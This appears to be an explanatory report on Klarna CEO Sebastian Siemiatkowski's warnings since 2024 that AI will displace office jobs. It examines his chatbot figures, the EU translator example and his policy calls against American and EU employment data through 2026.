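# Sebastian Siemiatkowski's warnings about AI job losses and calls for society to prepare

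## The February 2024 chatbot announcement and the first warning

Sebastian Siemiatkowski is the co-founder and chief executive of Klarna, a Swedish payments company and bank. Since February 2024 he has warned publicly that many people who work mainly with information in offices, such as translators, lawyers, bankers and programmers, will lose their jobs or occupations to AI. He wants politicians to prepare for this. Over the same period he has promoted the money and staff that AI saves Klarna, so anyone assessing his warning has to consider that he is also selling his company.

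Siemiatkowski grew up in Sweden, the son of Polish immigrants who struggled to find work, according to Fortune (2024). He and Niklas Adalberth founded Klarna in Stockholm in 2005. Shoppers mostly use it to pay later or in instalments, but it also takes full payments, issues cards and is a fully regulated bank. By March 2026 Klarna (2026) reported 118 million active users and one million retailers, and its shares traded in New York. At the time of the first warning, the company was smaller, still private, and had just made another annual loss. Hogg (2024), in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*, put the 2023 loss at $241 million on revenue of $2.27 billion, and noted a Bloomberg report that Klarna was talking to American banks about a stock market listing at a $20 billion valuation.

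Klarna's work with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, goes back to early 2023. Siemiatkowski had tried ChatGPT when it came out in November 2022 and wanted to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before everyone else did. It helped that the venture capital firm Sequoia held shares in both companies. Later in 2024, on the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, he said that he flew to San Francisco pretending to have other business there, found his two hours cut to thirty minutes, and pitched Klarna as a test customer. He recounted the pitch to Garfinkle (2024), in *Klarna’s CEO embraced AI by telling OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, as "I want Klarna to be your favorite guinea pig." Klarna then became the first European company to launch a ChatGPT plugin, according to OpenAI's customer profile *Klarna*.

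The chatbot grew out of a less visible project to settle disputes faster. When a shopper says a parcel never came and the merchant says it did, Klarna has to gather the evidence and decide who bears the cost, and it had always had a backlog of these cases. One team built a tool that fetched the relevant documents and helped staff decide. Siemiatkowski said on the podcast that the team had a demonstration ready within two months and had run out of cases two months later. Klarna then tried letting the model answer customers directly. Its rule was that customers must always know when they are talking to AI, but a bug hid this in a few thousand conversations, which created an accidental blind test. Klarna's staff read the transcripts and decided that the AI was doing well, though Siemiatkowski is the only source for this result.

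In December 2023, Siemiatkowski announced a hiring freeze for everyone except engineers. TNW's *Klarna freezes hiring, citing AI ‘productivity gains’* (2023) reported that he told the Telegraph tools like ChatGPT meant Klarna needed "fewer people to do the same thing". Klarna planned no layoffs but would shrink by not replacing people who left. He also called AI "a threat to a lot of jobs" across the economy, without giving figures, which came twelve weeks later.

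### The figures

On 27 February 2024, Klarna (2024) issued a press release about its AI assistant, a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's models that had been live worldwide for one month. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Satisfaction scores matched those of human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million. The most widely repeated claim was that the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time human agents would.

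The $40 million "profit improvement", divided by 700 agent equivalents, comes to about $57,000 each a year. In an interview soon afterwards, CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski explained that Klarna buys customer service from suppliers, and that $40 million was the difference between that year's budget for them and what it now expected to spend. The $57,000 therefore covers wages plus whatever else the suppliers charge. The saving is also measured against a plan, which may have allowed for growth, rather than the previous year's bill. It is unclear whether the saving is net of what Klarna pays OpenAI. A "profit improvement" ought to be, but Siemiatkowski's explanation mentions only the suppliers.

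The $40 million was modest for the company as a whole. On the podcast, Siemiatkowski compared it with revenue of about $2 billion, of which it was 2%. It was also about a sixth of the 2023 loss.

The drop from 11 minutes to 2 also needs careful interpretation, because human agents didn't necessarily spend 11 minutes working on each case. Siemiatkowski said on the podcast, where he gave the older figure as 14 minutes, that agents often handle several chats at once, so customers wait while the agent types to someone else. The chatbot answers immediately, and by his account most of the time customers save comes from eliminating that wait.

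### The warning

In the same press release, Siemiatkowski praised the assistant as good for customers, employees and investors, then warned that the launch "underscores the profound impact on society that AI will have". He encouraged "society and politicians to consider this carefully" and called for "considerate, informed and steady stewardship". He made no proposal in this warning and did not mention jobs.

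He was more direct on X the same day. Marginal Revolution's *Your friendly AI assistant (it’s happening)* (2024) reproduced the first lines of his post, in which he boasted of "staggering" data and listed the figures. In a longer extract in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* (2024), he then turned to the people who did this work, granting that the change may be good for society as a whole but adding that "we need to consider the implications for the individuals affected". He said Klarna was publishing the statistics to raise awareness, so that decision makers would recognise that "this is not just 'in the future', this is happening right now".

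He wrote that Klarna's contractors employed 200,000 people, so in the short term the agents would simply work for the contractors' other clients. In the longer term, he wrote, more companies would adopt the technology, and society would then need to think about the effects. His short-term reasoning is sound as long as the other clients aren't cutting back too. Seven hundred agents are about a third of one percent of 200,000, and a workforce that size can easily absorb them. But if every client reduced its need for agents in the same proportion as Klarna, the contractors would have work for about 47,000 fewer people.

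On the podcast, he gave a blunter reason for publishing the number 700. It was "a difficult number to share", and Klarna knew people would react to it, but he felt politicians were "too slow" in thinking about how AI would affect society. He wanted them to see that "this isn't just fun demos on Twitter". Asked what policy he would choose, he started with electronic identification for humans, which addresses fraud more than unemployment. He told CBS News that new jobs may appear across society, but that this is no solution for the particular person whom AI has replaced.

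### Why 700 was not a count of layoffs

Klarna was reducing its use of outsourced agents, who work for contractors and do not appear in its headcount. It had not dismissed 700 people, although many readers took the announcement to mean that it had. Klarna used about 3,000 outsourced agents on average. A spokesperson quoted in Tech.eu's *Power of AI is "happening right now" says Klarna boss* expected the number to fall to around 2,300, and Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna now needed "a little more than 2,000".

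Klarna had outsourced some of its customer service work only recently. HR Dive reported that in September 2023 the company moved about 500 of its own workers, some of them in customer experience, to Foundever, a customer service contractor. A few months later, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna employed no customer service agents itself.

Outsourcing also makes the consequences hard to trace. Siemiatkowski said on the podcast that nobody had lost a job over the chatbot, "as far as I know, at least". The qualification is important because Klarna may not know whether a contractor found other work for an agent or let the contract lapse.

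Investors were more worried about the contractors' prospects. TNW's *Klarna deepens automation fears* (2024) reported that shares in Teleperformance, a large French call-centre company, fell by as much as 28% to a seven-year low on 28 February, and that analysts linked the fall to Klarna's news. The stock recovered part of the loss within days but was still down 16.5% the following week, according to Fisher's *Teleperformance Shares Plunge to a 7-Year-Low Amidst AI Fears* (2024). The fall is evidence of what investors feared, but it is little evidence of what happened to any agent. Their fear matched the second half of Siemiatkowski's argument, that the contractors' other clients would do the same as Klarna.

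### Early doubts

Klarna did not publish its method for arriving at 700. Gizmodo's *Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People* immediately pointed this out and noted that Klarna had laid off about the same number of people in 2022. The article also called it tone-deaf to advertise how many people's work a machine can do and then worry about those people in the next paragraph.

Filippa Bolz, who led Klarna's policy and communications, replied that the chatbot was "in no way connected" to the 2022 layoffs and that Klarna had made no cuts because of it. She said the agents worked for four or five large partners with over 650,000 employees in total, and would move to other companies' work. (Siemiatkowski's post had said 200,000.) Klarna had shared the figure of 700, she said, "to indicate the more long-term consequences of AI technology". She did not explain how Klarna calculated the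 figure.

Gergely Orosz, the software engineer who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, took 700 to mean the number of agents working at any given moment. Round-the-clock service takes three eight-hour shifts, so by his reckoning the chatbot would replace 2,100 jobs at about $19,000 a year each. That is roughly two-thirds of the 3,000 agents, which matches the chatbot's two-thirds share of chats. But his reading conflicts with statements from Klarna's own people, who said the number of agents needed would fall by 700, from 3,000 to about 2,300.

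If Klarna's version is right, the figures imply that the assistant was getting the easy questions, a point Klarna did not advertise. The assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but did less than a quarter of the work. If the agents did nothing but answer chats, each chat left to a human took between six and seven times as much labour as each one the assistant handled. The gap is smaller if the agents also answered phones and email.

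Orosz found the same when he bought something through Klarna and asked the chatbot about it. He first called it "underwhelming" in a post on X, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *This £5.5B Start-Up Laid Off 700 Employees 2 Years Ago*, saying that it "recites exact docs and passes me on to human support fast". His longer write-up was more positive. The chatbot answered within 20 seconds, used the details of his order in its replies, and wrote Hungarian, his native language, as grammatically as a person would. He tried for 15 minutes to get it to invent something and couldn't. But it handed him to a human when his questions went beyond the documentation. He was one customer with one purchase, so his test can't show how often that happened across 2.3 million conversations. The press release doesn't define "handled", so it is unclear whether a chat still counted if the assistant passed it to a human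 after a line or two.

Orosz concluded that the assistant could replace most first-level support staff, who take basic questions before trained colleagues take over. He found the $40 million figure plausible but thought "revolutionary" was overdone. After Klarna had begun to bring human agents back into customer service, Fortune (2025) likewise concluded from outside engineers' evaluations that the bot had been more limited than bad.

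Orosz mainly compared Klarna with Citibank. An engineer who had worked at the bank around 2008 told him that it spent two years automating 95% of its telephone support requests, without any language model, and then closed a call centre of 7,000 people in Mexico. Orosz offered this as a reason not to be impressed by Klarna, but it is a much weaker reason not to worry about call-centre workers, because by the engineer's account far cruder software had already led to the closure of a call centre ten times the size of Klarna's 700.

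## What Siemiatkowski asked governments to do in 2024

In February 2024 Siemiatkowski asked politicians to pay attention but didn't tell them what to do. He gave his fullest answer on Sequoia Capital's podcast about the chatbot, published on 23 July 2024. Pat Grady, a partner at Sequoia, had asked what policy he would create with a "magic wand" to get people through the disruption. Siemiatkowski returned to the subject in late August, in interviews with the BBC and the Financial Times.

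### The "magic wand" answer

His first wish was an electronic identity for every person, "just like a passport, but an electronic one", which would also be useful to Klarna as a bank that lends to strangers online. He expected fraud to rise sharply because people on a video call can no longer be sure they are talking to a human. Klarna had itself made videos of an artificial Siemiatkowski that looked and sounded like him, and was about to send them to more than 1,000 of its largest merchants. He said no worldwide system of electronic identity existed, but thought even national ones would reduce fraud.

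He then turned to jobs and disagreed with both political camps. He said people on the left want to "stop the progress", and objected that less democratic countries may push ahead with AI anyway. He didn't explain on the podcast why that would be dangerous, but in August he told the BBC that Europe and the democracies needed to be "ahead in the evolution of AI".

That is a reason for democracies to keep developing AI. It is a weaker reason to let employers replace people as fast as they like, since a government could fund AI research and also require long notice periods or tax the savings. A defender of Siemiatkowski could reply that AI developers need paying customers, so limits on use would slow development too. Siemiatkowski himself argued against stopping AI development but didn't discuss slowing it down.

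Siemiatkowski said people on the right argue that "there's always new jobs", which he called "a little bit of a simplification". He had told CBS News that new jobs don't help the particular person whom AI has replaced. Later in the conversation, he guessed that AI would replace office work sooner than physical work such as driving a truck. If so, the remaining jobs may be the ones that displaced office workers are least prepared to do.

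Siemiatkowski himself thought society should let the technology advance and "offer something to people being affected", because "not everyone will be able to just retrain into something different". He said the answer lay "in that vicinity" and hoped politicians would have measures, "or at least plans or ideas". Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, asked which jobs AI would affect most, but neither she nor her co-host, Grady, asked what the support would be.

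### The Brussels translators

Siemiatkowski used the translators of European legislation as an example of why new jobs are not enough. He told Sequoia Capital that, if he remembered correctly, Brussels employed 10,000 of them. He said that ChatGPT and DeepL, a German translation service, had made them "basically almost redundant", then softened this to "you can at least reduce it dramatically". He doubted that the prospect of becoming "a YouTube influencer" would reassure a 55-year-old translator.

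He used the example again on Bloomberg Television in October 2025, this time citing 8,000 translators. He said AI could largely do their jobs, with some humans for quality assurance, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO Says AI Will Drive ‘Massive Shift’ in Employment*.

Both numbers are too high. In a post on EP Think Tank (2018), the European Parliament's research service said the EU had 4,300 permanent translators and 800 permanent interpreters, who work with speech. The 10,000 figure is more than twice the official count of translators, and the 8,000 figure is nearly twice. The count is from 2018, but the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has cut its translation staff since then.

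Many of these translators don't work in Brussels either. The Commission's translation department had 1,895 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026). About 800 of them (42%), including managers and support staff, worked in Brussels, and most of the rest were in Luxembourg. The European Union lists eight other translation services, including those of the Court of Justice and the Court of Auditors, also in Luxembourg, and the European Central Bank, in Frankfurt.

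Freelancers might account for part of the gap. The Commission sends about a third of its pages to contractors, but it doesn't give the number of people who translate them, and they needn't live near Brussels. The point about the 55-year-old holds despite the wrong total, but the error roughly doubles the number of people a government would have to help.

The claim that the translators were almost redundant is harder to check, because an institution can keep people it no longer needs. The European Commission's figures at least show what it has done so far. The 2024 figures come from its *Translating for Europe* (2025).

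| Commission translation department | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 1,944 | 1,895 |
| Share who are language experts | 70% | 68% |
| Pages produced | 2.34 million | 2.50 million |
| Share of pages outsourced | 30% | 36% |
| Pages of raw machine translation | 764 million | 890 million |

Staff numbers at the EU's translation department fell by 2.5% in a year, but they were already falling at about that rate before ChatGPT. *Interesting article about the role of MT at the EU's translation department*, a thread on a translators' forum, quotes a 2023 Politico report that the department went from around 2,450 permanent staff in 2013 to around 2,000 in 2023, or about 2% a year.

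Machine translation wasn't new to these translators either. The Commission launched its own service, eTranslation, in 2017. Its output nearly quadrupled from 197 million pages in 2023 to 764 million in 2024, with no matching collapse in staff. But most of those pages can't have replaced a translator's work, because the service now produces more than 350 times as many pages as the department and is also open to outside users such as small businesses and universities.

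Output per employee is a better test. Excluding outsourced pages, the department produced about 840 pages per employee in both 2024 and 2025. If AI were making most of the translators unnecessary, that number should be rising. The figure may understate employees' work, since in 2025 they also edited 43% more pages and had more contractors' translations to check. All the growth in translated pages went to contractors, whose output for the Commission rose from roughly 700,000 pages to 900,000. It is unknown whether the contractors needed more people for this or used the same people with better software. Job losses would be hardest to see among contractors, as with Klarna's outsourced agents.

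The law gives the Commission a reason to be careful. Law-making accounts for 57% of what the department translates, and the European Commission explains that all language versions of an EU law are equally valid. A mistake in the Danish version is therefore a mistake in the law itself. Somebody has to answer for the final text, but a person doesn't have to write the first draft, so this is compatible with Siemiatkowski's 2025 version of the claim, in which some humans stay on to check quality.

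The EU is also still recruiting translators. In competitions that opened in 2024, the year of the podcast, it sought 1,177 successful candidates across eight languages. EPSO's *Translator competitions* (2026), an update from the EU's recruitment office, shows that 12,852 people applied and 765 reached the reserve lists from which the institutions hire. For Danish, the office wanted 156 people and found 14. A place on a list doesn't guarantee a job, but the EU would be unlikely to seek so many translators if it considered them redundant.

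The University Times' *Europe Needs Your Talent* (2026) covered an event that the European Parliament's translation service held in Dublin in October 2026 to attract Irish graduates. The Irish Times' *‘The focus is finding people from Ireland’* (2026) called it a "big ask", because Ireland has the lowest proportion of secondary school students taking two or more foreign languages. However, Ireland is a special case because it has had more native English speakers than any other member state since Brexit, and Irish became a full working language of the EU only in 2022.

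At the EU's Translation Centre in Luxembourg, which mainly serves EU agencies, 77% of the translators surveyed called their workload unsustainable, according to the Luxembourg business magazine Paperjam. At the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, management plans to remove 46 support posts from the translation units and keep only 12 of them, in a mobile team. These posts belong to assistants, not translators. The staff union, Union Syndicale, objects in its leaflet *LING Restructuring* (2026) that the formatting software meant to justify the cut doesn't work yet.

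More than two years after the podcast, the one EU institution with recent figures has slightly fewer translators, and the EU is trying to hire more. Siemiatkowski was wrong if he meant that the institutions could already do without most of their translators, but he may still be right that they will need fewer over time. A 55-year-old on the permanent staff looks safer than he suggested, while a freelancer or a graduate looking for a first job may be at greater risk.

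### The August interviews

Klarna published its results for the first half of 2024 on 27 August. Its workforce had shrunk from about 5,000 to 3,800 in a year, and Siemiatkowski told the Financial Times that inside the company "we speak directionally about 2,000", without giving a deadline. *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete* (Hogg, 2024) reports that Klarna still planned to shrink without layoffs. Siemiatkowski told the BBC's Today programme that about 20% of the staff at a company like Klarna leave each year. At that rate, with no hiring, Klarna would shrink from 3,800 to 2,000 in a little under three years.

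He promised more money to those who stayed. Serrano quotes him in *This Is Klarna's Sebastian Siemiatkowski* as saying that higher revenue per employee would let Klarna "pay top class for the best talent", meaning the people who were learning to use AI. His message to staff was "less total labor cost, higher cost per individual", but he didn't say how much higher the individual cost would be. With 2,000 employees instead of 3,800, the average cost of each could rise by just under 90% and Klarna would still spend less in total.

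Hogg assumed that Siemiatkowski made all his public comments with Klarna's stock market listing in mind. Hogg also thought that Klarna might be overstating AI's part in its results, since falling interest rates had helped and many technology companies were cutting staff after overhiring during the pandemic.

Siemiatkowski also called for political action in the same round of interviews. Tech.co's *Klarna Boss Says He Can Operate on Half of His Staff* quotes him saying on the BBC that it is "critical for government to consider what could we do" to help "the group that could be affected", without stopping progress. Later accounts make this call less clear. Serrano wrote, without quoting him, that he considers any unemployment from AI "an issue for governments to worry about". Serrano is right that Siemiatkowski gave the task to governments, but the paraphrase makes him sound indifferent. Siemiatkowski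 promised higher pay to the employees who remained at Klarna, and offered nothing from the company to anyone else.

### How specific the proposals were

Of Siemiatkowski's 2024 requests, only the electronic identity is concrete enough for an official to start work on. He asked for support for displaced workers but did not say how it should work. The lack of detail is understandable, since he was answering a question he had not prepared for. But he complained in the same conversation that politicians were too slow, and they would have to settle several things he left open.

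Governments would first have to decide who qualifies for help. This is simple when an employer dismisses a translator and buys software. But Klarna shrinks by not replacing people who leave, so those who lose out include applicants it would otherwise have hired, and they will never know they were affected. A scheme that pays out on dismissal wouldn't cover them, or freelancers who stop getting orders. Outsourced customer service agents may live in a different country from the company that saves the money, and Siemiatkowski didn't say which government should help them.

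He didn't say how much support governments should provide or for how long, but his example of someone who can't realistically retrain suggests it would be expensive. A retraining course might last a year, while supporting someone from 55 to retirement could take a decade or more.

He said only that "society" might have "the luxury to at least support individuals", and didn't suggest that companies should hand over part of what AI saves them. Taxes on profits may already collect some of those savings, but they work badly for a company that makes a loss, as Klarna did in 2023. Governments also lose the tax on wages when a job disappears.

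He doesn't seem to have given details since. An English-language search found no later proposal from him on taxes, basic income, retraining or a contribution by companies, though he may have made one in Swedish. The retraining programmes in the written summary of the podcast are Sequoia Capital's advice to founders, not his. In October 2025 he was still saying that "society will have to figure out" what to do, PYMNTS reported.

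By February 2026 he was hoping for "a golden age of humanity", in which AI does more of the jobs and people are free to do other things, according to Fortune (2026). On the podcast, he similarly imagined robots serving people who "hang around and play football", and added that he would be one of the depressed ones because he loves his work. People who no longer worked would still need an income, and he didn't say where it would come from.

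## The 2025 and 2026 forecasts and the criticism of other tech leaders

In 2024 Siemiatkowski mostly talked about specific groups of workers, such as call-centre agents and translators. From January 2025 his forecasts covered all office work and then the whole economy, and he began to accuse other tech executives of downplaying the problem. He made these claims in four public statements over thirteen months.

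### The four statements

On 5 January 2025 Siemiatkowski wrote on X that "AI is capable of doing all our jobs, my own included". Lake (2025), in *Klarna CEO says he feels ‘gloomy’ because AI is developing so quickly*, quotes his reasoning. He described work as "simply reasoning combined with knowledge/experience" and thought AI developers had already made the most important advance, a machine that can reason. Because language models already held a great deal of written knowledge, he thought the ability to reason gave them everything a job requires. He called his work "a super important part of who I am" and found the thought that it might become unnecessary "gloomy", but he wanted to be honest about what he expected. The post drew enough of a reaction that he published an explanation the next day.

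In June 2025, Siemiatkowski said on the Times Tech Podcast that he expected AI to have "an implication for white-collar jobs", which "usually leads to at least a recession in the short term", and that he couldn't see how to avoid one. He also admitted that "making future statements about macroeconomics is like horoscopes" (Hogg, 2025, *Klarna CEO predicts AI-driven job displacement will cause a recession*). He said that many people in tech, especially chief executives, "tend to downplay the consequences of AI on jobs", and that he didn't want to be one of them.

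As evidence, Siemiatkowski cited emails he said he received almost every day from heads of large companies, who wrote about becoming more efficient and asked to compare notes. He gave no total for the jobs in those emails, but Thubron, in *Klarna CEO warns AI may cause a recession*, quotes him as saying that if he added them up, "it's considerable".

He repeated the accusation on Bloomberg Television in October 2025, saying that "a lot of my tech bros" were "not to the point" about a "massive shift coming to knowledge work". He accepted that new jobs would appear, according to the text of the interview in Advisor Perspectives' *AI Jobs Shock Is Coming and Firms Aren’t Ready, Klarna CEO Says*. But he objected, as he had in 2024, that they would come too late for people like the Brussels translator.

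Later estimates from McKinsey support him on this point. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers (modelled range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. The report also projects that more than 70% of the shrinking employment will be in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport. Lawyers and bankers, whom Siemiatkowski often has in mind, are mostly not in that group.

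On the 20VC podcast in February 2026, Siemiatkowski said he was "more in Dario's camp", referring to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. About the longer run he sounded more like Elon Musk, who predicts that work will be optional in 10 to 20 years, and he took the hope of a "golden age" from Musk. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) quotes him as expecting "a lot of turmoil" before then. A brief English-language search found no newer statement from him on jobs as of early December 2026.

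### Tasks, jobs and total employment

Siemiatkowski conflates three claims: that AI can do a task, that firms will therefore cut the job, and that fewer people will have work overall. Neither of the first two claims guarantees the next.

His view of what AI can do has held up best. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time, and the systems have improved since. But a job can include more than a benchmark covers. Akash Nigam, who runs the AI avatar company Genies, told Lake that a chief executive also needs emotional intelligence and adaptability, which he thought AI couldn't yet fully replicate.

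Siemiatkowski has since moved some way towards Nigam's position. In June 2025 he said that the value of the "human touch" would increase. On 20VC he argued that Klarna would still need people to deal with large partners such as Nike and Shein, because that business depends on relationships. If so, work isn't "simply" reasoning plus knowledge, and the January 2025 argument doesn't cover every job, though it may still cover most.

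Whether a firm cuts the job depends on what it does with the time AI frees up. The Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, on three possibilities. Employees may take on more valuable tasks, greater efficiency may attract new customers, or the employer may "take the savings". Siemiatkowski's correspondents were presumably interested in the savings, but people who write to Klarna's chief executive about efficiency are not a random sample of employers.

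The Strada Institute for the Future of Work surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025 and 13% said it fell, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These results run against Siemiatkowski's warnings, but less strongly than they first appear to. The survey counts employers, not jobs, so cuts at a few very large firms could outweigh hiring at many small ones. Hiring at a company that has only explored AI is also a poor guide to hiring at one that has reorganised its work around it.

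Announced job cuts are also ambiguous. *Här slår AI mot jobben* (Colliander, 2026), an article on a Swedish business site, reports figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Planned cuts in the US over the first eight months of 2026 were the lowest in four years, but AI was the reason employers gave most often. If employers gave their real reasons, AI may explain a large part of a relatively small total.

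Total employment doesn't have to fall even if many firms cut jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that higher productivity can reduce or increase employment in an occupation, depending on how strongly demand responds. If AI lets one translator do the work of two, the number of translators holds steady only if customers order twice as many pages. If orders grow by less, some translators have to look for other work, and total employment depends on whether they find it.

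### The American employment data by late 2026

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that retrains workers, published an estimate of how many white-collar jobs are missing from the American economy. They projected the 2005–19 growth trend to the present and compared it with actual employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the projected figure as about 33.4 million jobs and the actual figure as about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

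The researchers found that employers had mostly not hired these people in the first place, rather than laying them off. Klarna has shrunk in much the same way. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The 1.5 million estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier extended the faster trend of 2015–19 and arrived at twice as many. The two calculations also seem to differ in coverage, because *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon's paper, puts the shortfall at about 8%, which implies about 34.5 million actual jobs. Neither calculation can separate AI from other causes, and the November researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

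RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft fund it (Constantin, 2026, *RAISE US*). As a retraining organisation, it benefits if people believe workers need retraining, and its funders benefit if people believe AI can do a lot of work.

Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the white-collar sectors account for about a fifth of American employment, so 1.5 million jobs would be roughly 1% of the total. That is serious for the people who would have held those jobs, but it is far below unemployment of 10% to 20%.

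The Stanford study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, updated in August 2026, gives more detail on who is affected. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then tracked employment in each group.

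Across all ages, the researchers found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The researchers therefore say that employment of exposed young workers is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Nearly half the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and most of the adjustment came through reduced hiring, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of exposed young workers lost their jobs.

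The gap was 15% in the data up to July 2025 and has widened since. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, do not attribute all this to AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. Exposed young workers had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others by November 2022, so the later fall isn't just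 the end of a pandemic boom. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

Studies of whole countries have mostly found smaller effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work on Denmark and the US that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment, and a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring of juniors. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chandar, one of the Stanford researchers, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in an American household survey. The results are compatible, because a survey of the whole workforce can easily miss a change confined to people in their early twenties.

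If AI is behind the gap, Siemiatkowski has been right that it would reduce employment, but his example of a 55-year-old translator was the wrong one. Experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI show no comparable decline, and support for people who can't retrain before retirement wouldn't help a 23-year-old looking for a first job.

### From lost salaries to a recession

The published quotes from the Times podcast give the outcome Siemiatkowski expected but few of the steps. The usual reasoning would run as follows:

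1. Companies replace well-paid employees with AI, and the salaries stop.
2. Those households spend less. Colleagues who fear the same start saving.
3. Shops, restaurants and builders lose sales and cut their own staff.
4. Some of the unemployed miss loan repayments. Siemiatkowski did mention this step, saying that for credit losses to really increase, "people have to lose jobs".
5. Lenders absorb the losses and lend less, so spending falls again.

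If this goes on long enough, output falls across the economy, which is a recession.

The weak point is that the money a company saves on salaries doesn't disappear. It becomes profit, lower prices, higher pay for the remaining staff or payments to AI suppliers. Total spending falls only if the people who receive this money spend less of it than the former employees did. That is plausible if most of it goes to wealthy shareholders, who save more of their income, but less plausible if competition forces companies to cut prices. A central bank can also lower interest rates, and unemployment benefits replace part of the lost income.

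Slow hiring is also much less likely than mass layoffs to set off the spiral. When a company doesn't replace an employee who leaves for another job, nobody loses a salary. The applicant who misses out is worse off, but is often young, had no salary to cut and probably has no mortgage to default on. So far the American data mostly show slow hiring.

Siemiatkowski's word "usually" is also doubtful. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) points out that finance, information and business services normally lose jobs only in recessions. But in an ordinary recession, those losses are largely a result, because customers stop buying and employers then cut staff. He was predicting that job losses would come first and lead to a recession, and past recessions offer little guidance on that.

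The years since 2022 are a better test, although the job losses were small. Employment in these sectors shrank by about 2% while their output continued to grow, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). The sectors produce more than 40% of American GDP, and Levanon credits them with most of a nationwide rise in productivity. Evidently, a small, gradual loss of white-collar jobs can happen without a recession. It is unknown whether a loss ten times as large could, and Siemiatkowski never said how large a loss he expected or when it would come.

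### Whether other tech leaders play it down

Amodei, another tech executive, spoke up before Siemiatkowski. He gave his warning in May 2025, a month before the Times podcast, and also told people to stop "sugar-coating" the threat, Windows Central reported. Fore's *AI enabled Klarna to halve its workforce* also lists Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, among those who had raised the alarm by the time of the Bloomberg interview. In 2026, about 200 economists and AI leaders issued a joint warning, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*.

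These examples don't refute him, since he accused "many" executives, not all. But he doesn't name anyone in the published quotes, which makes the accusation hard to check. The best evidence would be a company that plans large cuts in private and denies them in public. In April 2026, US Senator Mark Warner told a conference that chief executives were publicly downplaying the cuts they were considering. Warner's account, like Siemiatkowski's emails, is second-hand and includes no names or numbers.

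At the same conference, the head of Scale AI said many companies were only using AI as an excuse for layoffs, according to Semafor's *CEOs, lawmakers, tech leaders diverge on AI workforce impacts* (2026). He and Warner could both be right, since an executive might well blame AI for past cuts, because that sounds better than admitting the company hired too many people, and keep quiet about cuts still to come.

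Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the excuse theory further in May 2026. He said that connecting AI with job losses was "too lazy" and that executives did it "to sound smart". He argued that AI had become productive only six months earlier and so couldn't explain layoffs from two years before. CTV News reported that he also considered it irresponsible to scare people.

Huang's timing argument holds against companies that blamed AI for broad layoffs early on, but it is weaker for customer service, where Klarna's chatbot was already handling two-thirds of the company's chats in February 2024.

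Huang makes a better argument in The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*, where he distinguishes the tasks in a job from its purpose. A radiologist reads scans, but the purpose of the job is to diagnose disease. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. AI is now used in nearly every area of radiology, but there is still a shortage of radiologists, and Hinton has admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis.

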